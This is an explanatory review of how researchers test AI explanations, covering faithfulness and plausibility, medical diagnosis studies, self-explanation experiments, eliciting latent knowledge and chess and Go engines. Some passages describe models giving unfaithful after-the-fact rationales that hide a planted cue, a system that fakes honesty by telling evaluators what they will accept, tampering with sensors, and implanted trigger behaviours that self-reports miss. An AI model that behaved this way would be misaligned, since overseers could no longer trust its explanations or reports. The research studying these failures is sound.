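# How to test the explanations given by current AI systems

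## What an AI explanation is and what can be measured about it

An AI explanation is an account, usually in words, of why an AI system's output is right, why the system gave it, or how the system arrived at it. Language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write such explanations when asked, and often when not asked. Researchers have also built tools that explain a model by measuring which parts of an input affect its output or by examining its internal activity. Any of these explanations can read well and still be wrong, so researchers test them by experiment. The right experiment depends on what the explanation is about and how someone wants to use it.

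In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. She was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt asked which one further symptom to ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its explanation was that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and that disturbed vision can be a sign that it is becoming severe.

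### What the explanation is about

The rationale, taken literally, is about the woman. It links her symptoms to a disease and the disease to a further symptom. An obstetrician could check each link without knowing that a machine wrote the rationale.

Most readers will also take the explanation to mean that the model produced the question about vision because these findings pointed to preeclampsia. That is a claim about cause and effect in the model, which medical knowledge can't settle. Testing it requires changing the description and running the model again. If the model still produces the question when the blood pressure is 115/75, the blood pressure alone did not determine the answer.

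To study the model's internal computation, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", units of internal activity that often correspond to a concept, and traced which features fed into which. Features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, were the strongest inputs to a group of features for preeclampsia, although the word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt. That group fed into features for vision problems and for protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. So the rationale included a real intermediate step, but it left out the rival diagnosis and the fact that some findings counted more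 than others. This is one textbook case that the researchers chose because the tracing worked; they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Many researchers want only the behavioural account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that researchers can test by changing the prompt. It explicitly excludes the internal computation and training data behind the behaviour. The paper uses "self-explanation" for a model's own account of what it did, without assuming that the model has special access to its own workings.

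### Four qualities that come apart

An explanation is true if its claims about the subject are correct. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. It is plausible if it convinces its reader, and useful if the reader can do something better with it than without it.

Jacovi and Goldberg did much to establish the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where they complained that researchers often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and believes that the reason reflects how the model reached the prediction. The worst possible outcome may be a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as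 the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

Varying what the model writes about the pregnant patient shows how far the four qualities can separate. Suppose it adds a correct paragraph about the proteins that a diseased placenta releases into the blood, which played no part in its answer. The paragraph is true, but a reader who cannot follow it is neither convinced nor helped. Or suppose the model applies a crude rule, that any headache in late pregnancy means preeclampsia, and reports exactly that rule. The report is faithful, but the rule is false, an obstetrician will not believe it, and it does not help her treat the woman. (An engineer who audits the model would find the same sentence very useful, so usefulness always needs a reader and a purpose.)

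An explanation can be plausible without having any other merit. Suppose the prompt contains a planted cue suggesting that the patient has gallstones. The model follows the cue and writes that pain under the ribs usually comes from the gallbladder and that the pain accounts for her blood pressure. A layperson may well accept this explanation, but it is wrong about the patient, doesn't mention the cue and could delay her treatment.

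An explanation can be useful without being convincing or showing how the system reached its answer. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People do better with this system because the highlights look more sensible beside the right answers, yet the highlights contain no information about how it decided. A doctor who had noticed the pattern would not need to find the highlights convincing, because she would know to check the answer herself whenever punctuation was highlighted.

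Experiments on real medical questions find milder versions of the same separations. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the written reasoning of ten models against that of an expert panel, over 3,033 combinations of case and model. Scores for reasoning rose and fell with scores for diagnosis (a rank correlation of 0.85). A model that picked its diagnosis by a shortcut and then wrote the textbook argument for it could produce the same correlation, so the result does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes for medical reasoning, points out more generally that a checklist verifies what a model states but not why, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

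*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions and gave up to five reasoning steps for each answer, with an exact phrase quoted from the question for every step. The researchers then blanked out the material for one step at a time and asked again. The models had originally answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but removing the material for a step changed the answer only about one time in ten.

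The nine steps in ten that could be removed individually without changing the answer may still have influenced it. Several findings in the preeclampsia case point to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could lose the headache and still give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues call single removals a lower bound on causal influence. They also found that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and read this as a sign of after-the-fact justification. However, the correction rate rests on very few questions, since ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct. The firmer conclusion is that readers should not assume the answer needed every listed step. A correct answer also does not show that its explanation is faithful. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often came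 with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

Explanations can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by producing a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that should reverse the decision. Running the model on the changed input shows whether it does. Larger models succeeded more often. When a prompt steered models through a rationale, their edits were smaller and agreed better with human views of the evidence, but were less faithful. Results like this support Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier argument that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility.

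An explanation can also convince people without helping them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the physician had started out right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the assistant, and in only 8 of 23 where they judged that one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more favorably. The study also cannot separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the assistant's answer, because no group saw the answer without sources.

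### The parts of a test and its level of realism

A full test has an explainer, which produces the explanation; a reader, human or machine, who receives it; a task for the reader; a comparison condition; and an outcome to score. (In a removal test like that of Afolabi and colleagues no reader takes part, and the unedited question serves as the comparison.)

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the explainer was GPT-4 and the readers were 101 American radiologists. Their task was to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four conditions: no help, GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with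 step-by-step reasoning. The outcome was the share of correct diagnoses.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, but that gain combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of being told the diagnosis. They scored 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the step-by-step explanations, though this excluded cases where the help could have mattered most. They also found that an explanation's correctness had little influence on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis.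 The experiment is therefore good evidence that the diagnosis and reasoning together helped radiologists, but weaker evidence that the reasoning itself did.

How realistic the reader and the task should be is a separate choice. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels:

- **Real users on the real task** ("application-grounded" evaluation). To test explanations meant for diagnosis, have doctors diagnose. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened task with expert readers, which is where the radiology experiment fits, and they ask for a baseline that the radiologists did not have: explanations written by other people.
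- **People on a simplified task** ("human-grounded" evaluation). Laypeople can often serve as readers. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. A volunteer could read the preeclampsia rationale and say whether the model would still ask about vision if the woman were not pregnant.
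- **Automatic proxies** ("functionally-grounded" evaluation). A formal property, such as how few factors an explanation uses, stands in for the human reader.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, though they thought proxies might also suit immature methods and cases where human experiments would be unethical. Researchers have mostly not run these experiments. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 with any kind of human study, or 0.7 percent. A keyword search will miss some, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the true share would be only about 7 percent. Many recent tests use a language model in place of a human reader. This makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but a person might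 not draw the same conclusions from the same text.

### Whether a language model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output only looks like an explanation. A language model produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. When a user asks why it gave that answer, it runs the same process again to produce text that suits a request for reasons. According to Sarkar, this new run has no access to the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the answer, so its text cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt does not help. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe. As a warning, he cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given them were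 real, then filed a brief containing those invented cases.

When a model writes its rationale, it still has access to some of what produced its answer, because the same weights process the same patient description and the model carries internal results from earlier positions in the text forward to later ones. Experiments can test whether the model uses this information. Sometimes it evidently does not. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Their tracing instead found two parallel paths, one that estimated a sum near 92 and one that worked out that the sum ended in 5. The explanation gave a correct way to add the numbers but was unfaithful to the model's computation. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own explanations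 helped other models predict its behaviour slightly better than explanations from different models that had given the same answer, an advantage that generic justifications would not produce.

One can reply to Sarkar by looking at behaviour, without taking a view on whether models have access to their own workings. Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model gives different heart-disease verdicts for two patients who differ only in age. Age affected the model's verdict, so an explanation that leads a reader to expect the difference carries information about the model, however the explanation was produced. Sarkar accepts something similar about usefulness. A person who has a model write a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does, and people successfully explain their own behaviour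 without mentioning their neurons.

Different computations can produce the same behaviour, so an explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour does not establish how the model works inside. For example, the schoolbook account of addition would let a reader predict every sum that the model gets right, but it would misdescribe how the model computes them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the work on faithfulness relies on the opposite assumption, that models with the same outputs must share the same reasoning. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since it simplifies what it explains, and recommend grading faithfulness by task and by type of input. Behavioural evidence can often be enough for a doctor who wants to know when to distrust the model's next diagnosis, but not for an auditor who needs to know how the model reached it.

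For the pregnant patient, the questions and the tests that answer them pair up as follows.

| Question | Quality | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation right about her illness? | Truth | Experts check its statements against the case |
| Did the findings it names sway the answer? | Faithfulness to behaviour | Change or remove the findings and run the model again |
| Does it describe the model's internal steps? | Faithfulness to computation | Trace the steps, suppress them and see whether the answer changes |
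| Do readers believe it? | Plausibility | Intended readers rate a mix of sound and faulty explanations |
| Does it show what the model would do with a similar patient? | Faithfulness to behaviour | Readers predict the model's answers with and without the explanation |
| Does it help a doctor diagnose her? | Usefulness | Doctors see either the answer alone or the answer with the explanation |
| Does it help a doctor catch the model's mistakes? | Usefulness | Include wrong answers and count how many the doctors accept |
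| Does the doctor learn something lasting? | Usefulness | Doctors diagnose new patients without the model, before and after |

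## Choosing a system whose skill and ability to explain differ

An obstetrician who checks the preeclampsia rationale already knows why the disease affects vision, so she can grade the explanation but doesn't need it. Explanations matter more, and are harder to test, when a system has knowledge that its reader lacks. If the reader learns nothing, the system may have lacked the knowledge, been unable to put it into words, or stated it correctly in terms the reader couldn't follow. To distinguish these cases, researchers look for systems that are much better at a task than at explaining it, in fields where they can measure both.

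Chess engines are the classic example of skill without explanation. An engine such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human, but it outputs a move, a numerical evaluation and a line of best play, with no sentences that anyone could test. For years, general language models wrote fluently about chess but played it badly, and a weak player's poor explanation may be a faithful account of its poor understanding. They have since improved a lot. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates the strength of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 on the rating scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. This is the level of a strong amateur, still far below the engines.

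The more informative systems lie between these two. QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues built by joining a chess engine to a small language model, plays at close to grandmaster level (a rating of 2697), yet an LLM judge scored its use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Skill and the ability to explain can also differ without anyone planning it. In *AstroMind* (2026), a benchmark of questions about what spacecraft are doing, the reasoning-focused model that was best at identifying threats got lower ratings for its written reasoning than a smaller model.

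### What a good test case needs

The system has to be more knowledgeable than the reader. Otherwise, a reader who does well after seeing an explanation may have already known the answer. A researcher can create this gap by choosing a stronger system or a weaker reader. For example, a grandmaster has little to learn about chess from GPT-5.6-Sol, but the system is far more knowledgeable than a beginner.

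Someone must also be able to check the answers without relying on the explainer or the reader. A strong engine can check whether a recommended chess move is good, bilingual speakers can check a translation, and a computer can check a formal proof. These checks show whether an answer is right, but not whether the explanation is faithful to how the system reached it. To test faithfulness, researchers can build a task that requires a hidden step, or train a known preference into a model, and see whether the explanation mentions that step or preference.

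The reader needs to know enough concepts to ask hard questions. In chess, for example, a piece is pinned if moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it to attack. Only a reader who knows about pins, such as a club player, can ask whether a pinned knight still defends its neighbour, and she may get an answer that she could not have worked out herself.

Ideally, researchers can also vary skill and the ability to explain separately. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) came close to this by connecting the same engine to the same 14-billion-parameter language model in two ways. In both versions, the language model could query the engine about a position and receive a short text listing the engine's top moves, with their probabilities and values. In one version, called LLAMIA, the language model also received 32 vectors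 computed from the engine's internal activity. The two versions were otherwise trained in the same way.

LLAMIA's game commentary scored 0.75 on an automatic measure, against 0.40 for the text-only version. When the researchers filled the extra vectors with a plain encoding of the board and gave the model no engine, the score was 0.29, so the vectors did not help merely by giving the model more room to compute. Twelve skilled players also compared commentary from LLAMIA and the text-only version, and favoured LLAMIA in 72 percent of 180 judgments. Its lead was wider for strategic insight than for accuracy. S I and colleagues call the loss from passing the engine's knowledge through text a "verbalization debt", and conclude that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses much of why a move is strong.

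This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. The text was a list of moves and numbers, and LLAMIA's better commentary was also text, so text can evidently convey more than that list did. The experiment also kept the engine the same, but the combined systems differed in skill. LLAMIA was also better at predicting human moves (53 percent against 45 percent on the standard test). The experiment does show that the connection between an expert system and a language model can limit an explanation, even when both stay the same.

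Another way to vary expression is to train only a model's reporting and leave its skill unchanged. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) did this with small add-ons to a model's weights. The researchers trained an add-on across models with known, implanted behaviours, then attached it to other models, which became better at describing their own behaviour. Even a minimal add-on had some effect, which suggests that the models already contained the information and needed little training to report it. The add-ons also produced many false positives, in which a model with none of the implanted behaviours reported one. A test of this kind therefore needs to include some models without implanted behaviours.

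### Early proposals: Klingon, French and Go

Christiano (2020) considered whether a model can report what it knows before current systems made this practical to test. *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* describes a language model trained on plenty of English and Klingon, with no translations and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it knows what Klingon sentences mean. But people who know no Klingon cannot tell which of two translations to reward. Having two models debate the answer doesn't obviously help either. If they disagree about whether a word means a great success or a minor one, the evidence is weak hints spread over many sentences, each of which also needs interpreting. Christiano expected the same difficulty wherever a model's intuitions rest on a large amount of data and no person shares them.

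A year later, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) turned this into an experiment by replacing Klingon with French. The experimenters take a model that predicts text in both English and French and divide its knowledge of French into a few categories, such as grammar, the literal meaning of expressions, and tone. They train it to answer English questions accurately about grammar and meaning, and pretend that nobody can check answers about tone. The model must know something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. After training, bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone to see whether it reports what it knows.

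Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so comparing the two scores would not show much. Christiano therefore recommended choosing one category and comparing a model trained on it with one that was not. The experimenters could also hold out a language, difficult sentences, or informal dialogue. Machine learning usually works better with many categories, but he wanted only three to five because the real problem involves a few large jumps, from questions that people answer quickly to questions that need careful thought, and then to questions that people never get right.

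He guessed that the plain version would fail and that extra training for plausibility would improve its chances. An English speaker who can't tell whether a French author is angry or sad can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question. Rewarding answers of the right kind leaves models that give either true answers or convincing false ones. Since the model has to give true answers about grammar and meaning, true answers about tone might also be the easiest for it to learn. A critic replied that optimizing for plausibility usually produces plausible answers that are only somewhat more correct, so it could hide the problem. This is a serious worry for anyone who plans to judge the result by how good the answers sound, though the bilingual graders would notice the errors.

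Christiano himself pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Honest answers about French are common in the text that models learn from, and convincing nonsense about French is rare, so a model might succeed by imitation and still fail on matters that no human understands. He suggested using games instead. A model could learn to play Go and to answer questions such as whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it.

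*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever really happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to train it to report the tampering. In the discussion under the report, a reader asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi, would make a good test if it could explain its reasoning for a move.

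The reply, from the report's side, was that AlphaZero would be a fine model for many parts of the problem, given several changes to the design:

- The people who train it to answer questions should be much worse at Go than AlphaZero. Amateurs of around 10 kyu, a casual player's rank, or weaker would do. With expert trainers the test would stop resembling a future in which nobody matches the system, and even moderately good players might be able to settle most questions by analysing the position at length.
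- They should still understand some Go. For a person with no relevant concepts, AlphaZero may have no knowledge that means anything, and teaching them the game from nothing is a different problem.
- The training should use human explanations and answers, because nothing else ties words such as "alive" to their meaning.
- The questions should be about the board. The aim is to learn important facts about a position that the questioner could not have found alone, and the reply did not expect the system ever to talk about why it chose a move.

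Restricting the test to the board makes it much cleaner, because whether a group of stones is alive does not depend on what AlphaZero computes, so a stronger analysis can check the answer. However, the test does not examine motives and, as acknowledged in the reply, would probably not detect a sabotaged AlphaZero. A later study of AlphaZero used the opposite kind of reader, grandmasters, who were taught the program's unfamiliar chess ideas.

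Part of the Go proposal soon became possible without training the player further. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 Go games with human comments. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of Go-playing networks, which technical terms a commentator would use about a position. The networks encoded several of these human concepts. This is evidence that a system like AlphaZero contains concepts that an explanation could describe, although the words still came from human commentators.

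*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept behaves exactly like an honest one until it is asked a question that they would get wrong. The held-out category in Christiano's design is therefore essential, because it covers something that the experimenters can check but the trainers do not know. The theorem does not establish how often training produces a dishonest system, which has to be measured by experiment.

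### Skills that models learn without words

More recent experiments create the gap on purpose, by training a language model in a skill and then asking about it. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, trained two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning first. There were four tasks:

- **Sorting.** The model puts four to eight whole numbers in increasing order. This was the easy baseline.
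- **Table lookup.** One table pairs Greek letters with numbers and another pairs numbers with colours. Given two letters, the model must find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour that goes with the difference. The instructions never mention subtraction.
- **Hot Square Capture.** In this invented game on a four-by-four board, each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time. A piece can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. Ryd solved the game completely, so the best moves are known in all 480 positions.
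- **Chess puzzles.** The model gives the first move of the solution.

In the lookup task, both tables change with every example, so the model cannot memorize which letters go with which colour. If it answers correctly with new tables, it has almost certainly used the difference between the two numbers, and an explanation that omits the subtraction leaves out a necessary step. In chess, by contrast, nobody knows in advance which considerations led a model to a move.

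After training, Ryd measured how often the model got the task right, how well it justified an answer it had just given, and, except in chess, whether it could state the rules in a fresh conversation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the true rules and graded the explanations. Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the quality of the explanations did not rise on chess and Hot Square Capture. The models typically invented rules, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. Ryd concluded that the models could not give a correct reason for what they did, except in sorting.

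Even the exception, sorting, is doubtful. The models often described the sorting rule correctly, though they sometimes claimed to be sorting alphabetically. But they could see the sorted list when they justified it, and increasing order is the most obvious guess. In Ryd's variant of the lookup task that used addition, the trained models named addition a substantial fraction of the time. They had guessed it about as often before training, so their correct answers were not good evidence of self-knowledge. Experiments of this kind should always ask the model the same question before training.

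Models can learn a skill while reasoning in words and still be unable to explain it. Ryd trained Llama and gpt-oss-20b on Hot Square Capture, letting them write freely before each move and rewarding good moves. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama began to give wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them.

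These results are less general than the title suggests. The training was narrow, and the models often did noticeably worse when the task changed slightly, for instance when they had to insert one number into a sorted list. A model that has learned a brittle trick may have no rule to report. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, and that damage may explain some of the failures. A commenter on the post objected that two small models without reasoning training might not represent others, but withdrew part of the objection after learning that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. The objection about size still stands, and Ryd agreed that testing more models would be good.

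*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained to follow restrictions on which ingredients it could include in a dish. Training raised compliance from 4 to 90 percent but lowered the model's score for listing its restrictions from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its retained knowledge of the same matters, tested in the third person, also fell from 93 to 36 percent, so the training had done some general damage. Even so, the model's reports about its own behaviour could be more accurate than a classifier trained on its internal activity. The paper concludes that the model had mainly lost the ability to list the restrictions on request. An experimenter who asked only for a list would have underestimated what the model could report.

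The best contrary evidence also comes from an experiment with easier questions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice between two options, such as which condo to buy. Random weights determined how much each character cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights. They then had the model choose between new options and used those choices to estimate how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each one.

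The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An untrained GPT-4o, asked the same questions, reached 0.10, so common sense about condos cannot account for the result. When the researchers then trained the model to report correct weights for half of the characters, its correlation on the other half rose to 0.74. These results show real but moderate self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues used a larger model than Ryd did and told it which attributes to rate, whereas Ryd's models had to come up with the rule themselves. It may also matter that liking high ceilings is the sort of trait that people have and describe, unlike subtracting the numbers of Greek letters.

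Other work suggests that models are worse at reporting rules than tendencies. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had learned in earlier training. Their reports identified the behaviour, such as switching to French, but not the special marker in the prompt that triggered it. An auditor relying on these reports would therefore not know when to expect the behaviour.

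*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind performance on the decisions, then emerged abruptly. If other skills follow the same course, a single test after training could come too early, so testing at several points would be better.

These tests mean little unless the model has the skill it is asked to explain. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a model to make predictions on 20 small datasets and to state the rule it was using. In ten cases, neither the predictions nor the stated rule matched the data, so there was no skill to explain. In the other ten, the predictions matched the data, and the stated rule also matched in six of them.

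A model can also hold information that its answers do not show. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked small models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were right over 90 percent of the time. Training the models on the task raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57 to 92 percent. Yuchi and colleagues note that a successful classifier shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A gap of this kind is therefore a reason to look for better ways of asking, but not yet proof that an explanation leaves something out.

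### Which system to choose

The last two options are theorem-proving models and general assistants. Theorem-proving models allow the most reliable checking, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. A general assistant paired with a novice reader is the easiest case to set up, because the novice already knows less about the subject than the assistant does.

| System | Skill | Ability to explain | What a test can show | What it cannot show |
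|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine alone | Superhuman | Moves and numbers, no words | Whether people learn from its play, and which human concepts it encodes | How well it explains, since it writes no explanations |
| Engine joined to a language model, such as QUEEN or LLAMIA | Up to about grandmaster level | Fluent, with mistakes about chess ideas | Whether a better connection to the engine improves the explanation | Whether the words report why the engine prefers a move, unless researchers also examine or alter its internal activity |
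| Model trained to act without words, such as Ryd's | High on one narrow task | Poor, often with invented rules | Whether a model can report a rule or step that the experimenters already know | How larger models explain skills that they learned more broadly |
| Theorem-proving model | Beyond experts on some problems | Complete formal proofs that people may be unable to follow | Whether an explanation helps people understand a result that is certainly true | How the model found the proof |
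| General assistant with a novice reader | Well above the reader, often within reach of an expert | Fluent | Whether novices learn, and whether they accept wrong answers | What happens when no human expert can check the explanation |

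## Chess and Go engines as test cases

Because chess and Go engines are stronger than any person, they can check claims that no human expert could settle. Stockfish evaluates a chess position in pawns, where +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In seconds, it can confirm or refute a claim that a capture loses to a particular reply. A short program can check simpler claims, such as which pieces attack a square. Recorded games also supply many new positions for testing what a reader has learned from an explanation.

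Reasons are harder to check than moves. Suppose an explanation says White is better because her pieces are more active. Stockfish can confirm that White is better, but not that activity is the reason. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with an engine but can no longer explain why. Engines don't give reasons, and experiments with them differ mainly in how they deal with this.

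### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas without words

One option is to leave out verbal explanations and see whether people can learn from the moves. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out promising lines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

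They represented each idea as a "concept vector", a list of weights on the units in one layer of the network. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen in some position and a weaker line that it had rejected. If z⁺ is the layer's activity at a given step of the chosen line, and z⁻ its activity at the same step of the rejected line, the vector v must satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

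The vector v represents something that is more present along the good line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The method selects the vector that satisfies the condition with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the method also needs some minimum margin. Adding rejected lines that branch off a few moves later narrows the choice further.

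Many vectors found in this way describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected "prototypes", positions in which the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a weaker one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

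For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students learned much less, even when they were also tested on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to have been better training material in general, so learning one concept does not fully explain the progress of the students trained on them.

To filter for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed its vector more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns did, regardless of how many patterns were used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Passing the filter is evidence that a concept is less common in grandmasters' games than in AlphaZero's, though a grandmaster might know the concept and rarely get to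 play it.

In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This weakened the black king's position so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

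Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
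|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and no set of changes that fits these counts gives a standard error below about 0.3. If learning had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about one time in nine.

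A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control condition, since the random-position comparison involved only the AI students. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or just that strange-looking moves are often correct in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that elite players look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped separate the two effects. Four of the world's best players matched AlphaZero's choices more often after studying its play, which is an encouraging proof of concept but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in the vectors.

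The experiment also provides a baseline for testing written explanations. If grandmasters can learn from moves alone, a test of a written explanation should compare what people learn from the moves with the text and from the same moves without it.

### QUEEN, a chess model that writes explanations

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to produce explanations in words. Their model, QUEEN, connects the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which has 240 million parameters, to the language model SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. Extra layers, spaced through the language model, draw on Leela's internal activity at several depths. The researchers first trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could work out, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, or which pieces would attack a given square after a series of moves. After this training, accuracy on new questions ranged from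 96 to almost 100 percent, depending on the type of question.

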